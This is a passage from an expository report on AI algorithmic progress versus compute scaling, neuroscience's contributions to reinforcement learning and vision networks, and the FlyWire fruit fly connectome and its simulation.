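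The result also depends on which solvers count as old. When a guess leads to a contradiction, all three solvers on the old team add a condition that rules out similar guesses. Satz, a 1998 solver without this technique, solved only 9 problems on the new machine. With solvers like Satz on the old team, algorithms would have won easily.

The three new solvers rank in opposite orders on the old and new machines. MapleSat, which won a 2019 competition, did best on the new machine but worst of the three on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware is part of the reason. If so, some algorithmic progress helps only on newer chips.

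### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of an experiment. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each with a measure of how well it predicted a standard set of texts. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error falls as a model grows:

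L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like a steady yearly increase in N and D, so a model from year t performs as if it had N·e^(at) weights and D·e^(bt) tokens. Fitting the formula to the data gives a and b, the yearly rates that best explain why newer models have lower error than older ones of the same size. Training compute is about 6ND, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate a + b.

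One study found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At about this rate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. Later papers usually apply this figure to 2012 to 2023, the span of the data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period as the efficiency gain. Algorithmic efficiency therefore doubled about 14 times and physical compute about 20 times, so algorithms account for 42% of the growth in effective compute. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have supplied four or five of the 20 doublings in physical compute. The rest came from larger budgets, longer training runs and chips designed for AI.

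Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold estimate. No pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warned that some methods might help large models more than small ones.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a different problem. The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms, but some are ahead, and the quality of a developer's algorithms may influence how much data it uses. If developers with better algorithms train on less data because they need less, the fit will underestimate how much data helps and attribute the difference to the passage of time. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Since the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, it could be nine times too high. Whitfill calls this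 a first pass, and the bias would go in the opposite direction if the best developers also use the most data. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Testing the inventions one by one

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer (3.6 million weights) with an older version, and measured the compute-equivalent gain of each newer component.

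Most gains were small. The largest, a factor of 1.87, came from applying normalisation before each block of the network instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. A better rule for adjusting the weights gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way to encode word positions gave 1.44, and a newer neuron function gave 1.17. Changing the schedule that sets the size of the weight adjustments changed the result by less than 5%.

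If the gains were independent, they would multiply, and together with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer they would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly and found a factor of only 7.9. They explain the gap by analogy with a Model T engine, which would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Testing a modern design by putting back one old part at a time therefore exaggerates what each new part contributed.

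Some inventions are hard to test on small models, so the team took estimates from other papers: a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these included, the combined factor is about 76, roughly 290 times smaller than the 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues closed most of the gap by training models of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The fitted curves imply a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement. The paper defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where the old method with compute C performs as well as the new one with compute C/f(C). Unless the improvement is scale-independent, in which case f is constant, a gain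 means little without a stated compute level.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. At very large scales, the efficiency lost by following the earlier advice grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the newer advice using published formulas. They assumed that developers had followed the earlier advice, which is uncertain for many models.

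The table gives their estimate for 2023, when a typical leading model in their trend used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Each share is a fraction of the total number of doublings, because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Mixtures of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
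| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about a 7-fold gain, or a fifth of all algorithmic progress, and spread the rest over the years. The gap between 3,360 and 22,000, a factor of 6.5, remains unexplained. A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained about 20-fold from all these inventions, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law provides in ten years.

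### How one invention can look like steady progress

A simple example shows how a single scale-dependent invention can produce a yearly trend. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls with compute C as follows, in units chosen so that the two methods tie at C = 1:

old method: error = C^(−0.10)

new method: error = C^(−0.15)

To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs compute of C^1.5, because (C^1.5)^(−0.10) = C^(−0.15). The compute-equivalent gain is therefore C^1.5/C = C^0.5. If budgets quadruple every year, C goes from 1 to 4, 16 and 64, and the gain goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. An analyst who compares each year's best model with the old method will find that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, even though no new algorithm has been invented since the first year.

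The measured exponents are closer together, at 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, but the effect is the same. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers with no new ideas. The series seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so it shows no yearly progress by that comparison.

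Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts this account and calls the 8-month halving time mostly an artifact of the method. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He also thinks some higher estimates count the same progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, network delays cut its chips' speed from 60% of peak to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% of peak speed has already included that gain.

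### Long extrapolations, data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the curves more than 100,000-fold, and small errors in the exponents have large effects. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still passing through the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress across this range, so that finding is firmer than the total. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and almost none learning how to train large LSTMs, and a better recipe for LSTMs could narrow the gap.

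Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that the paper may even understate scale dependence. The paper treats the gain from mixtures of experts as a fixed factor of 2, but two later studies found gains that grew with compute. One found a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Data is a larger omission. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, training each combination from scratch and scoring it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data contributed a factor of 12.0, and improvements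 in models contributed a factor of 3.7.

These gains don't multiply fully either. The newest recipe and newest data together improved on the oldest pair by 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years, rather than the 44 times that full multiplication would give. The experiment also starts with GPT-2, so it leaves out the switch to transformers. Patel and Han think carefully selecting data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. If so, data gains depend on scale in the opposite way, shrinking as models grow, and small experiments exaggerate them.

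Epoch AI considers both data and scale dependence important. It notes that AI capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. Distillation can have especially large effects. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

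Neither experiment covers post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from 10 times more pretraining compute, though their answers were more expensive. Forethought expects this gain to depend on scale too, because reinforcement learning can reward a model only when it succeeds, and small models rarely solve hard problems. No one has measured this cleanly yet.

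Observational data is unlikely to settle these questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated algorithmic progress from benchmark scores but found too few suitable models at different compute levels to check whether that progress depends on scale.

### The best models and the cheapest ones

The split between hardware and algorithms also depends on whether the question is about the best model available or the cheapest one that reaches a given standard. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a benchmark of difficult exam questions. They separated the effects of compute, progress shared across developers over time, and each developer's own methods.

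Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance among the best models. Compute grew by a factor of about 5,000 over the period, while shared algorithmic progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model near the bottom of the efficiency range needed 41 times as much compute to match one near the top. The study had no separate measure of data quality, so its efficiency estimates include gains from better data and distillation.

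Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes notes that by early 2026, a small open-source program called nanochat could train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, software tuning 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, so they are weak evidence for the split. But the overall drop is real, and cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part of it.

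### Hanson's conjecture

All these estimates divide the credit between hardware and algorithms as if they were separate causes. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, proposed that faster hardware itself produces better algorithms. He had noticed that hardware and algorithms seemed to improve at similar rates in many fields. On one production-planning benchmark, for example, processors became about 1,000 times faster over 15 years and algorithms 43,000 times more efficient. The similarity is odd, because large companies develop chips in a coordinated way, while algorithms come from many small groups that copy one another. Hanson suggested that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but researchers can't explore most of them until computers get faster.

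Some evidence from AI suggests that algorithmic progress depends partly on hardware. Krizhevsky needed a GPU to retrain AlexNet repeatedly for a year. Byrnes suggests that the mistake in Kaplan's scaling advice went uncorrected until 2022 partly because finding it took many very expensive training runs. Hanson predicted that algorithms for parallel machines would keep improving while those for serial machines slowed, since only parallel hardware was still getting much faster. The success of transformers, which suit parallel chips, fits that prediction, though it is only one case.

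Hanson later added that people may already know better algorithms that only help on bigger machines. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this idea, called scale dependence, more directly than the idea that compute helps researchers find new methods by letting them run trials. If chips stop improving, researchers who lack the compute for trials will find new methods more slowly, while a scale-dependent method that everyone already uses will immediately stop yielding further gains.

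The conjecture can't be the whole explanation. Ho and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms in which many stagnated while others improved enormously, even though researchers in all these fields had access to faster computers. The similar growth rates that Hanson noticed may also partly reflect selection, because people tend to measure progress in fields where there has been some. His advice to subsidise hardware research, on the grounds that algorithms will follow anyway, therefore seems too strong.

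### What this means for forecasts

Forecasters often extrapolate compute and algorithmic efficiency as two separate trends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, gives growth of 5 times a year for compute and 2 to 6 times a year for algorithmic efficiency. Separate extrapolation works reasonably well while compute keeps growing at its past rate, because the efficiency trend already includes the effect of larger compute budgets, but it can produce large errors when compute growth changes.

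In the power-law example, budgets quadruple and efficiency seems to double, so effective compute grows eightfold a year. If budgets stopped growing, a forecaster with two separate trends would still expect a doubling every year, but there would be no progress at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

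where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T then stays at 100, capability stays at 10,000, however much A improves.

Real progress lies somewhere between this and two independent trends, which is a wide range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares possible inputs for a forecast. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes a little over two years. If only the scale-independent gains from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper continue, it takes about 26 years. The second figure is too pessimistic as a forecast for fixed compute, because it leaves out better data, post-training and any new invention as important as the transformer. Forethought uses the same earlier version to estimate progress at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, and finds that efficiency doubled every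 13 months between 2017 and 2025 instead of every 7. Almost all of that gain came from the transformer, so extending the trend means guessing how often such inventions occur.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find with a fixed amount of compute. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho notes that they might still discover many improvements that work at any scale, but thinks this is probably hard, since nobody has done it so far. Forethought suggests that today's much larger budgets may let researchers find or use algorithms that they couldn't before. Either possibility would make progress at fixed compute faster than we would predict from the past. This matters for models of self-accelerating AI research, which take efficiency growth as an input.

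Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale also matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for governments to monitor. If most gains appear only at large scale, a limit would stay effective longer than those rates imply. Forethought concludes that a limit would also reduce the need to restrict research on algorithms. It also concludes that restricting this research while training runs keep growing would be less effective, because large runs make good methods easier to spot. But a limit would still weaken over time. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues measured took only about two years, and developers can keep lowering the compute a given ability requires by using better data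 and distilling larger existing models.

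## Dopamine and reward learning: what neuroscience has given AI

Ideas from neuroscience are harder to count than chips or FLOP because they leave few traces once engineers build them into a program. The best-documented exchange between AI and neuroscience concerns learning from rewards. Ideas went in both directions, and AI took more from psychologists' observations of animals than from neuroscientists' brain recordings.

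### A learning rule from animal experiments

Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned that a buzzer meant food, and began to salivate when they heard it. Later experiments showed that pairing a signal with food isn't always enough. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no surprise to learn from. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which two psychologists proposed in 1972, captures this by adjusting a prediction V in proportion to its error:

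change in V = α(r − V)

Here r is the reward and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it can't explain why a dog that has learned to expect food after the buzzer will also respond to a light that comes before the buzzer, even if food has never followed the light directly.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto solved this problem in the 1980s with temporal-difference (TD) learning, which predicts all the reward still to come at each moment. Its error is

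δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program adds αδ(t) to V(t). It doesn't have to wait for the final outcome, because the next prediction stands in for everything that happens later.

Suppose a light comes on at step 1 of a three-step trial, and juice worth 1 arrives at step 3. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let all predictions start at 0. In the first trial, the only error is 1, at step 3, which raises V(3) to 0.5. In the second trial, the error at step 2 is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the program now predicts reward at step 3, and the error at step 3 is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Nothing predicts the light, so the prediction just before it stays at 0, and the light's arrival causes an error equal to V(1).

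| Trial | Error as the light comes on | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (juice due) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The error moves backward from the juice to the light.

### Dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send signals to many other brain areas. Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that got juice for touching a lever when a light came on. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the recordings with the TD error. Before training, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If a monkey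 made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. These patterns are in the first row and the last two rows of the table.

Read Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals had rejected a forerunner of this paper seven times before one published it in 1996. The theory has since held up well. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes a task with several rewards in a row, in which the responses of monkeys' dopamine neurons matched the TD error in both size and sign. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) still treats the TD error as the standard account of these bursts. One weak point is that the model needs a separate prediction for each moment after the light. Schultz and colleagues conceded that virtually nothing was known about how the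 brain keeps track of such moments.

The dopamine recordings could not have inspired TD learning, because they came later. Gershman (2024) argues in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that even the behavioural data inspired it only weakly. Sutton and Barto published models of conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same experiments. Only the 1990 model used TD learning, which they had worked out in between by clarifying the engineering problem. But Schultz and colleagues wrote that behavioural data originally inspired the algorithm. The two accounts are compatible, because animal experiments supplied the problem and the idea of learning from errors, but not the term γV(t+1), which makes TD learning more powerful than the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

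### Distributional learning goes back to the brain

Standard TD learning predicts an average. If a reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance, it settles on 5, just as it would for a certain reward of 5. DeepMind researchers developed a version in 2017 that learns the whole range of possible rewards. One form uses many predictors that weight good and bad surprises differently. A predictor that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles where the two kinds balance:

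3 × (10 − V) = V, so V = 7.5

A predictor with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, the predictors show that the reward is a gamble. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports that using predictors with different biases can double a deep learning system's performance or more, partly because it helps the network form better internal representations.

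Dabney and colleagues then looked for the same thing in mice, using recordings from a Harvard laboratory. The mice received drops of liquid that varied at random among seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Some dopamine neurons switched from firing less than usual to firing more between the two smallest drops, and others between the two largest. If the neurons shared one prediction, they would all have switched at about the same drop size. A 5-microlitre drop made 13 of 40 neurons fire significantly more than usual and 10 fire significantly less. Neurons that reacted more strongly to good surprises also tended to switch at larger drops, as the theory requires.

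In a second task, each smell signalled a 10, 50 or 90% chance of a reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 gave significantly optimistic responses to the 50% smell and 9 gave pessimistic ones, when chance alone would produce about three of either kind. The researchers also reconstructed the actual distribution of drop sizes from the neurons' firing rates.

The differences between neurons don't seem to arise because the mice were more hopeful on some days. The laboratory recorded most of the neurons in different sessions, but a mouse's anticipatory licking didn't predict whether a neuron would be optimistic, and a few neurons recorded at the same time in one mouse also differed. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate frontal cortex.

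Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, wrote that finding the algorithm in mice gave them more confidence that AI research was on the right track. This is a modest benefit for AI, since the algorithm had already outperformed other algorithms on Atari games before anyone looked for it in mice. Gershman thinks such convergence is the most realistic use of neuroscience. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that suggests it's worth pursuing.

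### Convolutional networks

The other famous idea that AI took from neuroscience is the convolutional network, the design behind AlexNet. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some neurons in a cat's visual cortex are excited by light only in one small region of the visual field, and are inhibited by light just beside it. Kunihiko Fukushima based his neocognitron (1980) on their work. The neocognitron alternates layers that detect a pattern with layers that tolerate small shifts in its position. Yann LeCun's digit-reading networks were of this type.

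Here neuroscience did come first, but engineers departed from it by copying the same detector to every position. Hubel and Wiesel had found neurons whose receptive fields varied in shape and symmetry and were between 4 and 10 degrees wide. Gershman points out that the copying contradicted their data from the start but made the networks practical. A 5-by-5-pixel detector fits in 576 positions on a 28-by-28-pixel image. Separate detectors would need 576 × 25 = 14,400 weights, while copies share the same 25.

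### Where the analogy stops

Backpropagation has no established counterpart in the brain. If a neuron feeds two others through weights w₁ and w₂, and their errors are e₁ and e₂, its share of the error is proportional to w₁e₁ + w₂e₂. A computer can use the same weights to send the errors back. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, so a brain would need a separate return route that matched the forward weights. Dopamine doesn't solve this problem, since in the TD theory it broadcasts roughly the same signal to large areas, while backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every weight. The cortex may use a rough approximation of backpropagation, but nobody knows whether it does.

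Transformers are even less like brains. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* notes that they have no internal sense of time and no working memory apart from the text they reread. Attention would also be awkward for neurons to implement, because it multiplies the activity of some units by the activity of others rather than by fixed weights.

Some claims that AI borrowed an idea from neuroscience are doubtful. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* traces dropout, the random switching off of neurons in AlexNet, to the randomness of real neurons. But Krizhevsky and colleagues explained it as a computationally efficient way to get the effect of averaging many networks. A resemblance to the brain is easy to notice afterwards and isn't evidence that the idea came from the brain.

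### Whether the debt is current

Citations are a rough measure of influence over time. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) analysed 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's language models. The share going to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Psychology received 2.6% of all the citations. Its share of citations to fields outside computer science has grown, but Wahle and colleagues think this is probably because language programs now deal with emotion and well-being, which has little to do with how the models learn.

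Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, found that modern AI papers refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. A summary of the study, *evolution of AI*, on co-author Iyad Rahwan's website mentions a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science".

Neither study directly measures neuroscience's influence. Wahle and colleagues sorted papers into 23 broad fields, and neuroscience isn't one of them. Citations also miss older influences, because researchers don't cite Hubel and Wiesel every time they use a convolution. The figures are better evidence of where researchers now look for new ideas, which is increasingly within computer science.

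The oldest part of a current language model owes the most to neuroscience. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons in 1943, Donald Hebb argued in 1949 that learning happens at the connections between neurons, and Frank Rosenblatt built a network in 1958 that learned by adjusting its connections. The weights in modern models descend from this work. Most later parts, including attention and the kernels and parallel training methods that make large models possible, came from engineering.

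Developers use reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, to train reasoning models, but often without TD learning. For DeepSeek-R1, the training program had the model write several answers to each question and compared each answer's score with the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answers have an error of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The program then rescales these errors. This method resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule of 1972 more than TD learning, because the program makes no new prediction partway through an answer. Other developers have trained language models with such predictions, so TD learning hasn't disappeared, but a leading model can be trained without it.

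Expensive neuroscience experiments have contributed even less to AI than ideas from neuroscience have. In slides for a National Academies workshop, a neuroscientist who had worked on MICrONS, a large project to map part of a mouse's visual cortex, asked why the project hadn't had a bigger impact on AI. The neuroscientist noted that AI researchers can test an idea from neuroscience cheaply on a computer, and questioned whether costly experiments were worth funding to advance AI.

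### Does AI still need the brain?

Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, called the human brain "the only existing proof" that general intelligence is possible. They argued that any new kind of computation neuroscientists found to be critical to a mental ability would be an excellent candidate for use in AI. Zador et al. (2023), whom Gershman quotes, went further, calling neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI and saying that faster progress requires more investment in neuroscience.

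Neuroscience was essential to AI at the start and helped again with vision, but it is hard to call it an "essential driver" of progress since 2017, when the largest advances came from transformers, better data and far more compute. The brain also matters less as proof that machines can do intellectual tasks, now that language models do so many of them with a very different design.

TD learning shows that a principle borrowed from animals can be as general as one from mathematics, since it builds in almost no knowledge of any particular task. Sutton, who helped to invent it, later wrote "The Bitter Lesson" in favour of general methods that use more computation, and TD learning fits that advice. "The Bitter Lesson" argues against copying the brain's details more than against studying the brain, so it doesn't support the view that scaling makes neuroscience unnecessary as strongly as it may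 seem to. The success of scaling also doesn't show that it is the only way to reach these abilities, or the most efficient.

The strongest evidence that something is missing is how much data the models need. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 12. Llama 3 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as many words. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, suspects this gap exists because AI researchers have neglected what the brain trains itself to do (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel). Language models mostly learn from one simple goal, predicting the next token, while evolution may have built many specialised goals and rewards into the brain and switched them on at different ages.

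Marblestone draws on Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning with inborn reactions. For example, a primitive visual system makes a person flinch at a small dark thing that moves quickly toward them. The learning part learns to predict the flinch from all the information available to it, and so comes to react to the words "there's a spider on your back", even though evolution could not have built in a reaction to them. This would explain how a small genome can produce a capable brain, since the genome has to specify a learning method and a list of rewards but none of the knowledge. Marblestone cites as tentative support maps of cell types, which show many more specialised types in the steering regions than in the cortex. He would expect this difference if genes wire the steering regions directly.

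Parts of this already have counterparts in AI. Developers often train one model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions as rewards for another model. Like Byrnes's flinch predictor, the first model extends a limited set of reactions to new situations. Marblestone also thinks the cortex may be able to predict any missing part of its input from any other part, whereas language models by default predict only what comes next. But DeepSeek moved the middle of some of V3's training documents to the end, so that the model learned to fill gaps as well. If what AI lacks is the brain's training goals, developers may find them without help from neuroscience. Marblestone admits he is guessing, and wants neuroscientists to map a whole mouse brain to find out.

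Comparing children with language models also exaggerates the gap. Children learn from sight, sound and touch as well as words, and evolution has prepared them to understand the world. Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much such preparation matters. People finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 when the researchers disguised objects such as ladders, monsters and keys. However, children born blind take in far less sensory data and grow up just as intelligent, so the amount of sensory data can't be the whole explanation.

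In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes makes the bolder claim that the human brain proves there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. Yann LeCun wants to replace today's language models with a loosely brain-inspired design that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, people are investing large sums in such alternatives.

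Language models keep improving, which is evidence that they haven't reached a dead end, but there could still be a better method that nobody has tried. Byrnes expects the method he has in mind to need "frighteningly little training compute". If he is right, a shortage of chips would do little to delay it, and forecasters couldn't predict its arrival by extrapolating the growth of compute. They would have to guess when someone will have the idea, and neuroscience might help someone have it sooner.

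## Mapping and simulating the fruit fly brain

Whole brain emulation would not require anyone to discover how the brain learns so efficiently. Researchers would copy a particular brain into a computer, and the copy might work even if nobody understood why. They would need three things:

- a scan that shows every neuron and every connection
- models of how each neuron and synapse responds to its inputs
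- a computer with enough speed and memory to run the result

Brain emulation needs a computer, a scan and models, and progress on one can't replace another. If the computer were ready in 2030, the scan in 2040 and the models in 2060, the emulation would arrive in 2060, and a faster computer wouldn't bring that date forward. A forecast therefore depends on which of the three takes longest. The fruit fly offers the best evidence so far, because researchers have mapped its whole adult brain and begun to simulate it.

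### How FlyWire mapped a brain

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes one for the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. It came from the FlyWire project, which used electron microscope images that Zheng and colleagues released in 2018.

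To make such images, researchers preserve the brain with chemicals, stain its membranes with heavy metals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. The microscope sends a beam of electrons through each slice, revealing individual synapses too small to see with an ordinary light microscope. Software then aligns the slices and traces each neuron from one slice to the next.

Tracing a neuron is hard because small errors add up. A branch 1 millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. A program that made a mistake on one slice in 10,000 would trace the whole branch correctly less than 1% of the time. Each mistake either breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons together.

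AI did most of the tracing for FlyWire. According to *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, convolutional networks divided the images into neurons and found the synapses. People then corrected the errors. Fly laboratories started by correcting the neurons they were studying, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge corrected most of the rest, with help from volunteers.

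*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the human work at 33 person-years. When Zheng and colleagues traced 120 neurons in the same images, they took an average of 11.2 hours per neuron. At that rate the whole brain would have taken about 780 person-years, so AI removed roughly 96% of the labour. To map brains, neuroscientists now depend on convolutional networks, which engineers had adapted from findings about the cat's visual cortex.

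The map still has gaps. The software detected about 130 million synapses in the whole brain, and only 42% of them link two mapped neurons. Many of the others are probably on fine twigs that nobody has attached to a neuron. But an earlier map covers part of another fly's brain, and where the two maps overlap, their strong connections largely agree.

### What the wiring predicts

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a working simulation of about 127,400 neurons. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that drains back toward a resting level. Spikes from other neurons raise or lower the voltage, and when it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A spike from one neuron pushes the voltage of the next by

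push = s × n × W

where n is the number of synapses between the two in the FlyWire map. The sign s is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, which software had predicted from the microscope images. W is the strength of a single synapse and is the same everywhere in the brain. If W were 0.25 millivolts and the threshold were 7 millivolts above rest, a spike through 20 excitatory synapses would push the voltage up by 5 millivolts. That push would fade unless another spike followed within milliseconds.

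Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, W. They set it so that strong signals from the fly's sugar sensors drove MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, or proboscis, at about 80% of its maximum firing rate. They then simulated switching on each of 106 cell types in the feeding region, and used light to switch on the same cell types in living flies.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
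|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%, but always guessing "no" would have been right for 87%. The model's positive predictions are more informative, since 10 of the 11 were correct and they included 10 of the 14 cell types that work. The wiring also matters. Sugar signals activated MN9 in all 100 simulations with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths at random.

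Two of the failures show what the map leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, apparently because Phantom silences a neuron that was inhibiting the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also missed Usnea, another cell type that drives feeding. In real flies, disabling a gene needed to process neuropeptides (slow chemical signals that the map doesn't show) in Usnea cells had the same effect as silencing the cells.

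The two behaviours that Shiu and colleagues tested, feeding and grooming, are also favourable cases because both have well-known sensors and simple outputs. Even very strong sugar signals activated only 455 of the model's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their normal resting levels.

### The fly in a virtual body

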